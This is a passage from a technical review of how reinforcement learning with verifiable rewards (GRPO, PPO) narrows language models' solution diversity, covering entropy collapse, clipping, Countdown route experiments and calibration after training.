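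η · A⁺ · K · (π_A − π_B)

The gap keeps growing, because a larger difference in probability produces a larger change at the next step. Even two equally likely paths become unequal, since one of them will by chance appear more often in some group.

Lochab and colleagues checked this in a small simulation with a softmax over a fixed list of outputs, three of them correct. GRPO concentrated the probability on the correct output that was most likely at the start. When all outputs started equally likely, it still settled on one correct output, but which one depended on chance.

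They describe the loss as irreversible once a path's probability falls well below 1/K, because training will then rarely sample it. That is probably too strong. A path with a probability of 0.01 still appears in about 8% of groups of eight runs. If it is the only correct run in its group, its advantage is +2.65, compared with +1 for each correct run in a group that is half right. Rare paths are therefore most likely to recover on hard questions, where the more common path doesn't fill the group with correct runs.

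### Wrong answers in the same model

The formula gives the opposite result for two wrong responses. Their rewards are 0, so the log-ratio of C to D changes by

−(π_C − π_D)J

With the starting values in the table, the log of the ratio of C's probability to D's changes by −0.2 × 0.4 = −0.08 per unit step. C is twice as likely as D before the step and 1.85 times as likely after it. C, the more common mistake, loses probability faster, and the two are almost equally rare by the time accuracy reaches 0.99.

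In this model, the exact gradient on a question can't make the reasoning model settle on one wrong answer to it. If wrong runs come to agree more, the cause must be either sampling or the parameters that the question shares with other questions. Sampling is the less likely cause. C gains on D when a group happens to contain more runs of D than of C, but this should even out over many groups because they usually contain more runs of the more common mistake.

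Shared parameters could have a lasting effect. Suppose the model can answer most geometry questions in the training set correctly by assuming the figure is symmetrical. Training will reinforce that assumption, and the model may then make it on a question where the figure isn't symmetrical, so that more of its runs give the same wrong answer. The correction from that question is weak if the model rarely gets it right, because the formula multiplies the correction by J. At J = 0.01, the change of −0.08 would shrink to −0.002, and many groups would contain no correct run and so provide no signal.

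Training a model on some questions also affects its certainty on other kinds of questions. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems. The model's token entropy fell on non-mathematical prompts too, though by less than on mathematical ones.

The result for wrong answers also depends on each answer having a single path. Suppose ten paths, each with a probability of 0.04, lead to one wrong answer, and a single path with a probability of 0.2 leads to another. At J = 0.4, a unit step lowers the logits of the ten paths by 0.016 each and that of the single path by 0.08. The first answer goes from being twice as common as the second to 2.13 times as common. A mistake that the model can reach in many ways may therefore make up a larger share of the wrong runs, even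 without shared parameters.

### How far the simple model applies

Nearly all of a language model's parameters affect every response, and responses don't have separate logits. Two solutions may share most of their steps, so reinforcing one can also make the other more likely. Lochab and colleagues partly allow for this by treating each option as a cluster of solutions with the same strategy, but the clusters in a real model still share parameters.

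Whether the gap between A and B grows also depends on the optimiser. Under the natural policy gradient, a method that corrects for how strongly each parameter affects the probabilities, a logit changes in proportion to the advantage, without the factor π_i. A and B have the same advantage, so their log-ratio stays fixed. Wu and colleagues' ideal update also keeps it fixed, because it multiplies the probability of every correct response by the same factor. AdamW, which most RLVR experiments use, rescales the gradient separately for each parameter and matches neither method exactly.

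Real models nevertheless lose variety among their correct solutions. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six RLVR algorithms. They grouped the valid solutions to each problem by strategy and computed the effective number of strategies, which is the exponential of the entropy over the groups. By that measure, the two correct paths in the example above count as 1.75 strategies at the start and 1.31 once accuracy reaches 0.9. In the study, the effective number fell for every trained model with enough data to report. The simple model predicts this fall, but shared parameters or other causes could also produce it, and each model had only one training run.

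### Which updates lower token entropy

Most research on the narrowing has measured token entropy rather than whole solutions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, explain its fall with a result about the softmax. After a small update, the entropy of the next token changes by approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov(log π, Δz)

where Δz is the change in each token's logit and the covariance is taken over the model's own probabilities. The covariance is positive when tokens that were already likely receive the larger increases, and entropy then falls. If the larger increases go to unlikely tokens, entropy rises.

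*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways an update can raise entropy and two ways it can lower it.

| | Likely token | Unlikely token |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct run | Update makes it more likely: entropy falls | Update makes it more likely: entropy rises |
| In a wrong run | Update makes it less likely: entropy rises | Update makes it less likely: entropy falls |

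In their formula, a token counts as likely if its probability is above e^(−H), where H is the entropy at that position. In the customer-support example at temperature 1, the entropy was 0.96, so the threshold was 0.38. Looking up the order had a probability of 0.637, which is above the threshold. Escalating had a probability of 0.202, which is below it, so reinforcing that choice would raise entropy even though it was the second most likely option.

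According to *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), training lowers the entropy of the distribution over whole responses if the likely responses tend to be right, and raises it if the unlikely ones do. In the four-response example, the most likely response is initially wrong, and entropy rises from 1.280 to 1.287 over the first unit step. The ratio of A to B also grows during that step, so a model can move towards one correct path while its total entropy increases.

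This part of the account still allows that agreement could reflect a firm view. The covariance is large when the model's confident answers are already right, and Cui and colleagues interpret the high values early in training as a sign of good calibration. They also found higher covariance on easy problems than on hard ones. Some of the fall in entropy may therefore come from the model becoming more confident where that was justified.

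### How well the covariance predicts the fall

Cui and colleagues compared the covariance with the measured change in entropy while training Qwen2.5-7B, treating each whole response as a single choice. The two curves had similar shapes, and the covariance stayed positive throughout.

They also calculated a covariance value for each token at the first training step. The top 0.02% of tokens averaged 5.654, against 0.003 for all tokens, and they conclude that a few outliers play the dominant part in the collapse. Their figures also support a different reading, in which the net effect is small because large positive and negative values nearly cancel. The top half of the tokens averaged 0.152, so the bottom half must have averaged about −0.146. The outliers supply only about 1.5% of the top half's total, but they still matter, because removing them would cut the overall average by more than a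 third.

Other tests of the theory disagree with each other. Yu and colleagues used the covariance over the full vocabulary to predict whether entropy would rise or fall between neighbouring checkpoints, and were right in 42 of 44 cases. If entropy fell in nearly every case, though, always predicting a fall would have done about as well. Hao and colleagues tested predictions of the size of the entropy change at individual tokens in three models. Cui and colleagues' estimate was almost uncorrelated with the measured change (rank correlations of 0.04 to 0.08), while Hao and colleagues' own formula reached 0.61 to 0.72.

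These results are compatible because the theory has two steps. The first relates the change in entropy to the actual changes in the logits, and is nearly a mathematical identity for small updates. The second replaces those changes with a token's advantage, a substitution that shared parameters and the optimiser make less accurate. The theory predicts the direction of the overall change in entropy more reliably than it identifies the tokens that cause it.

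### Learning from successes and learning from failures

Jin and colleagues argue that tokens with positive advantages, those in the correct runs, cause most of the fall in entropy. Since the model mostly samples tokens that are already likely, reinforcing them usually concentrates the distribution, while penalising them spreads probability over the alternatives.

They tested the idea by training one copy of the model without the tokens that had negative advantages and another without the tokens that had positive advantages. The scores are averages over five mathematics benchmarks. The base model's entropy was measured before training, on 1,000 training prompts.

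| Training | Final token entropy | Single-try accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.366 | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Correct runs only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Wrong runs only | 0.884 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

The model trained only on wrong runs is almost as accurate on a single try as the one trained only on correct runs, but its entropy is 60 times as high. This is among the best evidence for the by-product account, because it shows that a model can gain most of the accuracy without the collapse in entropy. Hao and colleagues saw the same contrast in entropy in their own experiments. High entropy was a disadvantage outside mathematics, where the model trained only on wrong runs had a pass@64 of 44.3%, compared with 52.5% for the one trained only on correct runs.

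The number of updates per batch had a similar effect. When Jin and colleagues increased it from one to four, final entropy fell from 0.118 to 0.018 and pass@64 fell from 74.4% to 71.3%, while single-try accuracy rose only from 44.1% to 45.0%. Less varied training data also tended to lower entropy, though a model trained on about 600 problems was about as accurate as one trained on all 17,000.

### Does accuracy have to be paid for with entropy?

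Cui and colleagues proposed that accuracy and entropy are linked by a simple law. They trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code, without any measure to preserve entropy. On average, 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy came in the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps. They fitted each model's accuracy R and entropy H with

R = −a · exp(H) + b

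where a and b are constants for a given model and training set. Accuracy approaches a ceiling of b − a as entropy approaches zero. With made-up values of a = 20 and b = 65, reducing entropy from 0.5 to 0.1 would raise accuracy from 32.0% to 42.9%, and using up the rest would add only another 2.1 points.

Cui and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 36 training steps of the Qwen2.5 models and used it to predict accuracy over the next 200, with typical errors of 0.9 points in mathematics and 1.2 in code. Changing the reinforcement learning algorithm didn't change the curve for Qwen2.5-7B. *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models* (2025) later derived an approximate version of the formula, but under restrictive conditions, including an expected reward of 1 for the fully trained model and a learning rate that shrinks exponentially.

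Cui and colleagues interpret the formula to mean that accuracy is gained at the expense of entropy. The fit alone can't establish that. Accuracy rises while entropy falls during a training run, so a smooth curve could link the two even if neither caused the other. A stronger test is to control entropy independently. When Jin and colleagues held entropy near its starting value, accuracy on AIME 2024 still rose at least as far as under ordinary GRPO. In Yu and colleagues' comparison of six algorithms, the ranking by accuracy didn't match the ranking by entropy, and the leading algorithm depended on model size.

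Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship may not be universal, since other researchers had seen different patterns with other models and data. They attribute the ceiling to how entropy behaves in language models, not to an intrinsic limit of reinforcement learning. The formula is best understood as describing training with one common recipe.

### How clipping changes entropy

Clipping, which is part of that recipe, limits how far training moves a token's probability from its value when the model produced the run. With the usual setting of 0.2, training stops reinforcing a token in a correct run once its probability reaches 1.2 times the old value, and stops penalising a token in a wrong run once its probability falls to 0.8 times the old value.

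The upper limit mostly affects unlikely tokens. A token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the limit at 0.012, while one with a probability of 0.9 can never reach it, because its limit is 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. Hao and colleagues confirmed this pattern by counting the clipped tokens early in training. Reinforcing unlikely tokens in correct runs is one of the two kinds of update that raise entropy, so the upper limit lowers entropy by restricting those updates. The lower limit raises entropy, because it prevents further penalties on unlikely tokens in wrong runs.

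*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proved both effects for a simplified model in which one token has most of the probability at each position. That condition is common in practice. In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one token had a probability of at least 0.9 at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps. The paper also tested the result with AdamW and shared parameters by copying a model partway through training and changing only the clipping in its next update. The upper limit lowered entropy and the lower limit raised it, whether or not the other limit was active.

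Their experiments with random rewards separate the effect of clipping from the effect of learning. A random reward doesn't depend on the response, so the model can't learn anything about the questions or their answers from it. Without clipping, the expected change in entropy under such a reward is zero to a first approximation. With both clipping limits at 0.2, however, Qwen, Llama and Olmo models became more certain (their entropy fell) because the upper limit had the stronger effect.

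True rewards also lower entropy for other reasons. When Park and colleagues removed the upper limit, entropy rose under random rewards but still fell under true ones. Jin and colleagues varied the limits while training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on true rewards.

| Lower limit | Upper limit | Final token entropy | Single-try accuracy | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.539 | 44.0% | 73.8% |
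| 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.016 | 43.9% | 67.8% |
| 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.047 | 42.2% | 69.4% |
| None | None | 0.067 | 45.0% | 72.0% |

With both clipping limits removed, entropy still ended more than 80% below its starting value of 0.366, so clipping can't be the main cause of the collapse. But raising the upper limit from 0.20 to 0.28 left the model with about 30 times as much entropy and lowered single-try accuracy by only one point. So large a difference in entropy would be hard to explain by what the two models had learned about mathematics.

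Jin and colleagues found that responses were less varied when token entropy was lower, but lower entropy does not necessarily mean that answers agree more. Comparing the answers that the models in this table give to the same questions, at equal accuracy, would show how much of their agreement depends on the clipping setting.

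## Are the dropped solution routes lost or only no longer started?

Both accounts imply that a trained model's runs will look alike, but they differ on which solutions stop appearing. If training gives the model a firmer view, it should mostly drop lines of reasoning it can't complete. If the similarity is a by-product of the updates, the model may also drop working routes because it rarely took them. In that case, it should still be able to complete many of them once something makes it start.

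Ordinary sampling doesn't show whether a missing route is lost or only no longer started. Zhou and Li (2026) tried to tell the two apart in *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, using a number game whose solutions a program can list in full.

### Starting a route and finishing it

In Countdown, a player receives three or four numbers and must use each exactly once to reach a target by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. For example, 4, 5, 7 and 9 make 24 as 4 × 7 − (9 − 5) and as 4 × 9 − 7 − 5. With so few numbers, a program can try every possible expression. Zhou and Li's solver counted expressions that differ only in the order or grouping of sums and products as one solution. A separately written program found the same solutions to all 500 puzzles they checked.

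They grouped the solutions by opening, meaning the first number and the first operator. Both solutions above open with "4 ×". The 150 test puzzles had 379 openings that could lead to a solution, about 2.5 per puzzle. The chance of solving a puzzle through a particular opening is then

P(solve through this opening) = P(start with it) × P(finish correctly after starting with it)

Suppose a model starts with "4 ×" in 30% of runs and finishes 40% of those correctly, so 12% of all runs solve the puzzle this way. If training cuts the starts to 1% of runs but raises the finishing rate to 60%, that share falls to 0.6%, or about two runs in 320. These solutions have nearly vanished from the samples even though the model has become better at completing them.

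### Accuracy and coverage during training

Zhou and Li followed two training runs. They trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, GRPO's predecessor, and tested published checkpoints of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct trained with GRPO. They sampled 320 answers per puzzle at temperature 0.7 and top-p 0.9. Coverage is the share of a puzzle's valid solutions that appeared at least once in those answers, averaged over the puzzles.

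| Training run | Step | Pass@1 | Pass@256 | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0 (base) | 0.001 | 0.228 | 0.097 |
| PPO | 25 | 0.005 | 0.416 | 0.189 |
| PPO | 50 | 0.051 | 0.596 | 0.337 |
| PPO | 150 | 0.323 | 0.457 | 0.152 |
| PPO | 275 | 0.285 | 0.385 | 0.111 |
| GRPO | 25 | 0.121 | 0.750 | 0.467 |
| GRPO | 450 | 0.429 | 0.621 | 0.268 |

Between steps 50 and 275 of the PPO run, coverage fell by two thirds. The paper reports that single-try accuracy rose more than fiftyfold over the same steps, but a rise from 0.051 to 0.285 is less than sixfold. The larger figure is consistent with measuring the gain from step 25 instead.

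The PPO run's final checkpoint also solved more puzzles within 256 tries than its base model did, and its coverage was slightly higher. But the base model wrote fewer than 3% of its answers in the required format, so its scores are a poor measure of which puzzles it could solve. Zhou and Li therefore measure the loss from step 50, the earliest checkpoint with stable formatting. Coverage also peaked there, so measuring from that step gives the largest possible fall. The model's answers narrowed after it had learned the format, but the PPO figures don't establish whether it ended with fewer solutions than its base could have produced.

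Accuracy also began rising before coverage fell. On a separate set of 300 puzzles, the GRPO model's pass@1 rose from 0.142 to 0.321 between steps 25 and 100, while its coverage rose slightly, from 0.358 to 0.385. By step 450, pass@1 had reached 0.516 and coverage had fallen to 0.258.

Coverage would also fall if the model stopped solving some puzzles. The PPO model solved 91 of the 150 puzzles at step 50, and at step 275 it solved 58 of those and no others. On the 58 it solved both times, coverage still fell from 0.564 to 0.286, so the model was using fewer of the available solutions to puzzles it could solve.

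The trained model could still produce some of the missing solutions under different sampling settings. Zhou and Li tried 20 combinations of settings on the final PPO checkpoint, and the best one, at temperature 2, raised coverage to 0.194. That was still well below the 0.337 at step 50, and pass@1 dropped to 0.238.

### Counting from the untrained model

*Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2026) makes a comparison with the model before any RLVR, using a new benchmark called ModeBench. A program checks each answer and identifies which solution, or mode, it represents. The five kinds of task are Countdown, algebra, graph colouring, meal planning and short Python functions. A mode is a way of reaching the answer in Countdown and algebra, and a distinct valid answer in the other three.

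Their measure of variety is the chance that two correct runs on the same problem give different solutions:

1 − Σ q_i²

where q_i is the share of correct runs that give solution i. It is one minus the agreement rate, applied to correct solutions instead of final answers. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it equals 0.54. Because wrong runs don't enter the formula, a model can't score higher just by being right more often.

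d'Aliberti and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on each of the five tasks, repeating each experiment with five random seeds. Variety fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of algorithm and task. Before training, the model solved 73 of the 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, it did so on as few as 22.

These are losses relative to the untrained model, which the PPO run on Countdown couldn't establish. But the training prompts asked for only the answer, without reasoning, so the losses concern a different kind of output. A model that always returns the same graph colouring has lost variety in its answers, but it may never have used more than one method to find them.

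### Where the probability fell

Zhou and Li looked for where in a solution the narrowing happens by giving early and late checkpoints the same correct solutions, written by the solver. For each checkpoint, they recorded every token's negative log-likelihood, −ln p, which rises as the token becomes less likely.

| Training run | Solutions scored | Rise per token before the first operator | Rise per token afterwards |
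|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, steps 25 to 275 | 1,530 | 4.50 | 0.28 |
| GRPO, steps 25 to 450 | 232 | 8.08 | 0.71 |

In the PPO run, a typical token in the opening became about 90 times less likely, while a typical later token became 1.3 times less likely. The largest change came at the first number, which helps decide the opening.

Per-token figures exaggerate the contrast between the opening and the rest of the solution, because the opening is about two tokens long and the rest about eleven. Summed over tokens, the rise was 8.5 before the first operator and 3.1 after it, so the opening accounts for roughly three quarters of the change.

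Part of that change is probably unrelated to routes. By step 450, the GRPO model gave the average opening token a probability of about one in three million. If that probability reflected only the model's choice of opening, most alternatives would never appear in 320 runs. But the same checkpoint's correct answers still used 57% of the openings that could lead to a solution. The trained model may have stopped writing in the solver's style, whichever route it takes.

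### Supplying only the opening

A more direct test is to start the route for the model and see whether it can finish. Zhou and Li added a phrase such as "Let me try: 4 *" to the text, giving the first number and operator, and let the model continue. They chose up to two workable openings per puzzle and counted a run as successful only if its solution used the opening it was given.

| Checkpoint | No opening supplied | First number and operator supplied | Whole first calculation supplied |
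|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, step 50 | 0.009 | 0.113 | 0.102 |
| PPO, step 275 | 0.018 | 0.212 | 0.276 |
| GRPO, step 25 | 0.056 | 0.131 | 0.143 |
| GRPO, step 450 | 0.104 | 0.188 | 0.225 |

The PPO model's figure rose sharply, from 0.018 to 0.212, when the opening was supplied. Some rise was almost certain, because the model no longer had to choose the opening and only had to finish it. The test setup also hurt the PPO model, which solved only 6% of puzzles by any route when no opening was supplied, compared with 28.5% in ordinary sampling. The setup did not hurt the GRPO model, whose rise, from 0.104 to 0.188, was much smaller.

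Two other comparisons are better evidence of what the model can still do. For the PPO puzzles, about 7% of the possible ways to continue from a supplied opening reach the target, so a rate of 21.2% is about three times the rate expected from random arithmetic. The late checkpoints also finished more of the supplied openings than the early ones. Across 359 openings that the researchers matched exactly between steps 50 and 275, the finishing rate rose by 10.7 percentage points while the model's own starts became more concentrated.

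Zhou and Li attributed 65.5% of the gain in the PPO model's success rate to that improvement in finishing and 34.5% to the choice of opening. Training had improved the model's arithmetic as well as narrowing its range of openings.

The opening given to the model must be specific to work well. On a retry after a failed attempt, the late PPO model completed the chosen route in 21.1% of runs when given a completed first calculation, but in only 2.3% when given a general plan and 1.5% when given the first number alone.

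### Routes that had disappeared

Averages over all openings include many that the model still uses, so a better test is the 28 openings that made up at least 5% of the PPO model's starts at step 50 but never appeared in 320 runs at step 275. When Zhou and Li supplied these openings, the late checkpoint completed 52.9%, compared with 47.5% for the early one. Given the uncertainty, the true change could be anything from a moderate loss to a larger gain, but not the collapse one would expect if the model had forgotten how to finish.

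For 24 openings that the model had kept using, the completion rate was 65.8%. The model may therefore have dropped somewhat less reliable openings, as the firm-view account predicts, but with so few openings the difference could easily be chance. The dropped routes still work more than half the time, so they were hardly bad enough to abandon altogether, and the by-product account explains their disappearance more naturally.

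The late model completed fewer of the openings that had been rarer all along. In a larger set of 250 puzzles, the researchers supplied 276 openings that the model never used, and it completed only 8.7% of them. That is close to the 7% expected from random arithmetic on the main test puzzles, although the two sets aren't directly comparable. The 28 openings in the first test may have had a high completion rate because they had been common fairly recently.

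Success also depends on how much of the calculation remains. On four-number puzzles, the late checkpoint completed 4.9% of the supplied openings, compared with 1.5% at step 50 and 1.3% for random arithmetic. So most of the successes came from three-number puzzles, where the opening leaves little to work out. In another four-number test, the late checkpoint's advantage over the early one shrank as more of the calculation remained.

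The final checkpoint solved none of the 33 puzzles that the PPO model had stopped solving, even with 2,048 runs each. Zhou and Li then took failed runs on 32 of these puzzles and inserted a workable opening where the model was about to try again. The model completed the route begun by that opening in 17.6% of cases. But restarting the attempt without an opening also led to a correct solution in 11.7% of cases, always by a different route. In ordinary sampling, the final checkpoint had produced no readable answer to any of these puzzles. Some of them probably went unsolved because runs ended without an answer, not because the model had lost access to every solution.

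### Ordinary mathematics problems

No program can list every solution to a typical mathematics problem, so Zhou and Li used the first complete calculation in a response as a rougher substitute for the opening. They sampled 64 runs per problem on six benchmarks, from grade-school questions to AIME 2024, and computed the entropy of the first calculations. The Qwen models are base models and the versions that SimpleRL-Zoo trained from them. OLMo-3 went through supervised fine-tuning, then preference training (which teaches a model to favour the better of two responses), then RLVR.

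| Model | Pass@1 | Pass@64 | Entropy of first calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 0.379 | 0.754 | 1.06 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, after RLVR | 0.510 | 0.760 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, base | 0.377 | 0.774 | 1.21 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, after RLVR | 0.546 | 0.774 | 0.71 |
| OLMo-3 7B, after fine-tuning | 0.447 | 0.781 | 1.19 |
| OLMo-3 7B, after preference training | 0.508 | 0.784 | 1.27 |
| OLMo-3 7B, after RLVR | 0.613 | 0.828 | 1.14 |

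The Qwen models began their solutions in fewer ways after RLVR, although pass@64 didn't fall. Higher accuracy doesn't explain the drop in entropy, because entropy fell even more among only the correct GSM8K answers, from 0.89 to 0.29 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Over 256 runs on each of 200 GSM8K questions, the base model used an average of nine different first calculations per question, and the trained model used just over two.

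One GSM8K question asks how many cookies Henry baked last year. This year he meant to bake twice as many, baked 15 more than that, dropped 5 and had 110 left. A solver can work backwards (110 + 5 = 115, 115 − 15 = 100, 100 / 2 = 50) or write an equation, (2x + 15) − 5 = 110. The Qwen base model worked backwards in 10 of its 59 correct runs. After RLVR, it worked backwards in none of 64 runs and used the equation in 53. OLMo-3 still worked backwards in 6 of 64 runs after RLVR. These counts sort runs by their first calculation, which is only a rough guide to method, because one of those 6 OLMo-3 responses begins with 110 + 5 and then puts the result into an equation.

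To test whether the trained Qwen model could still use dropped beginnings on these problems, the researchers supplied first calculations that the base model had used and the trained one had not. The trained model then reached the right answer in 85.0% of cases on GSM8K and 71.3% on MATH500, almost the same rates as for a wider set that included beginnings it still used. This suggests that the dropped beginnings did no particular harm. But the model could have returned to its usual method after the supplied calculation, so the scores don't prove that it could complete the old method.

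RLVR raised OLMo-3's single-try accuracy by 10.5 points and also raised its pass@64. The model lost about a tenth of its entropy, while the smaller Qwen model lost 30%. The two models differ in data, algorithm and earlier training, and we can't tell from this comparison which of these mattered. Zhou and Li also fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several solver-written solutions per Countdown puzzle. That model covered 70.9% of the valid solutions at a pass@1 of 0.333, whereas the GRPO model covered 26.8% at 0.429. When they continued its training with GRPO, token entropy fell to a low level, so a broad starting point didn't keep the model from becoming more certain of its choices.

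### Larger models and changes of prompt

The models in these training experiments are small, but some much larger ones also give few solutions. d'Aliberti and colleagues ran OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol 512 times on each of 32 graph-colouring puzzles at the easiest level. It found an average of 2.5 distinct colourings per puzzle, while puzzles of this kind have about six. It is unknown how much of this concentration RLVR caused, because the base model isn't public.

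GPT-5.6 Sol could still easily produce some of the missing solutions. When the researchers removed guidance on the order of operations from the algebra prompt, eight correct responses to a problem contained nearly one more distinct solution on average. Qwen2.5-0.5B models that the researchers had trained themselves kept giving a single solution after the same change. Raising the temperature as far as 2 also recovered almost no variety in small models trained with Dr. GRPO. A route that reappears after a small change of wording was probably not lost, but one that stays missing could be either lost or very strongly suppressed.

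Zhou and Li recovered some coverage on Countdown by blending the later layers of the final PPO model with those of an earlier checkpoint. D'Aliberti and colleagues preserved variety by training repeatedly on stored solutions.

### How the written reasoning converges

Zhang, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting RLVR Training Data via Structural Convergence of Reasoning*, measured variety across whole responses, not just their openings, while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO and with DAPO. At each checkpoint they sampled 32 responses to each of 300 training questions and calculated three measures. Lexical diversity is the share of distinct word sequences, logical diversity depends on how often two responses entail or contradict each other, and semantic diversity is the average distance between numerical representations of the responses' meanings. All three declined steadily under both algorithms,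 even though DAPO has a higher clipping limit meant to encourage exploration.

They also looked for three-token sequences that appeared in at least half of the responses to a question, and had GPT-4o sort them into restatements of the problem, stock phrases and mathematical reasoning steps. The mathematical steps increased fastest. Changes in politeness or layout wouldn't explain that increase, but higher accuracy would explain some of it, since correct solutions to the same problem tend to contain the same equations.

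For most questions, Zhang and colleagues found that the responses fell into a handful of groups with similar reasoning steps, rather than converging on one path. Among questions from the training set, 45% had no more than two groups, compared with 22% of questions the model had not trained on. The model's habit of repeating mathematical steps was not limited to the questions it had trained on, since repeated steps increased from 856 to 4,673 on training questions and from 840 to 3,476 on new ones.

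The difference is large enough to help identify training questions. Their detector samples 32 responses to a question and counts the edits needed to turn each one into the response most similar to it. This count was lower for a training question than for a new one about 70% of the time, averaged over eight models. On one model, rewording the training questions reduced this only from 72% to 71%, so the similarity among responses doesn't depend on the exact wording of the question. The test didn't check whether the rewording changed the answers.

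### Habit and knowledge

The routes that the PPO model had used often and then abandoned were more likely no longer started than lost. The model could still complete them about as well as before, and mainly needed to be given the first step. The rarer routes are less clear, because a low completion rate after training may mean that the model lost the ability to complete them or that it never could do so reliably.

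If a model no longer starts a solution route but can still complete it, this gives some support to both accounts of why its answers agree. It fits the by-product account because there was no good reason for the model to stop using the route. It also leaves the firm-view account possible, because a model can confirm an answer only by a route it can still carry out.

Countdown can't show whether a model's final answer stays the same when it takes a different route. The question gives the target number, so every correct run ends on it, and a run can check its own result against it. In most mathematics problems the answer is unknown at the start, and a different route may lead to a different number.

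The GSM8K test with supplied calculations comes closest to checking for that, but Zhou and Li scored only whether the final answer was right and didn't compare the wrong answers with those the model usually gives. On a question the trained model normally gets wrong, a dropped route might lead to the same mistake or might be the one that used to reach the right answer.

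## Does agreement also rise when the answer is wrong?

A model's runs may agree more after RLVR because the model holds a firmer view of the answer, or because its sampling has collapsed onto fewer answers. Both explanations predict more agreement on questions the model gets right, so those questions are little help in telling the two apart. On questions it gets wrong, a firm view should weaken, so its runs should give many different answers, whereas collapsed sampling can make runs agree as closely on a wrong answer as on a right one.

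### Measuring agreement among wrong runs

Let a be the chance that a run is correct, and w_1, w_2 and so on the probabilities of the wrong answers. The chance that two wrong runs give the same answer is

s = Σ w_i² / (1 − a)²

The numerator is the chance that two runs give the same wrong answer, and the denominator is the chance that both are wrong. Their ratio is the s in the earlier formula for overall agreement.

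Suppose that before training, a model gives the correct answer to a hard question and each of nineteen wrong answers with probability 0.05. The table shows two ways training might change these probabilities. In the first, the correct answer's probability rises to 0.9 and the wrong answers share the rest equally. In the second, the model gives only two answers, both wrong, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1.

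| | Accuracy | Overall agreement | Agreement among wrong runs (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| After, settling on the right answer | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| After, settling on a wrong answer | 0 | 0.82 | 0.82 |

The last two rows look the same without an answer key. Average accuracy on a whole test can rise while the model settles on wrong answers to some questions, and s would reveal those cases.

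Averaging s over many questions can mislead, though. Suppose a model's wrong runs match 5% of the time on one question and 80% of the time on another. If the model always answers the first question correctly after training, the average over questions that still have wrong runs rises from 0.425 to 0.80, even though s for the second question hasn't changed. A fair comparison has to use questions with wrong runs both before and after training. It also needs each question's s from before training, because the base model may already have favoured the same mistake. On questions with three wrong options, s can't fall below 1/3.

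### Token probability and stated confidence after RLVR

Most research on wrong answers after RLVR measures confidence rather than agreement, using token probability or stated confidence. Token probability is the probability the model assigned to the text it wrote. Stated confidence is a number the model writes after its answer when the prompt asks for one. Training can raise one while lowering the other.

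Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on mathematics problems. They report that its mean confidence on AIME 2024 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its over-confidence error rose from 0.312 to 0.362. Over-confidence error is a variant of expected calibration error, which sorts responses into bins by confidence and averages the gap between each bin's confidence and its accuracy. The variant counts only the bins where confidence is higher than accuracy.

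They don't name the confidence measure behind these figures, but their full results show that the error values, 0.312 and 0.362, are based on token probability. Both are averages over five mathematics tests, not results for AIME 2024 alone, which are in the next table.

| AIME 2024 | Accuracy | Calibration error | Over-confidence error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability, before | 27.5% | 0.461 | 0.431 | 0.750 |
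| Token probability, after GRPO | 42.5% | 0.370 | 0.505 | 0.736 |
| Stated confidence, before | 25.8% | 0.534 | 0.550 | 0.674 |
| Stated confidence, after GRPO | 40.0% | 0.515 | 0.510 | 0.556 |

The over-confidence error grew for token probability and shrank slightly for stated confidence. The overall calibration error fell for both, partly because accuracy rose, as Ma and colleagues point out. Stated confidence became clearly worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC fell to 0.556, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

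The exact sizes may be unreliable. Two of the over-confidence errors in the table are larger than the total error, which the published formula doesn't allow, so the calculation may have averaged over only the over-confident responses. The mean confidence of 0.88 is also hard to reconcile with the table, because mean confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the calibration error. That limits the untrained model's mean confidence to 0.74 by token probability and 0.79 by stated confidence, so the curve that starts at 0.88 must come from different responses or a different calculation.

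A second comparison had mixed results for stated confidence. Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, trained two Qwen models with GRPO on mathematics and tested them on mathematics and on questions from other fields, most of which were factual or required several steps of reasoning.

| Stated confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics, before | 41.2% | 0.54 | 0.58 |
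| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics, after | 56.9% | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, before | 55.6% | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics, after | 66.6% | 0.32 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B, other fields, before | 51.4% | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3-8B, other fields, after | 47.2% | 0.48 | 0.55 |

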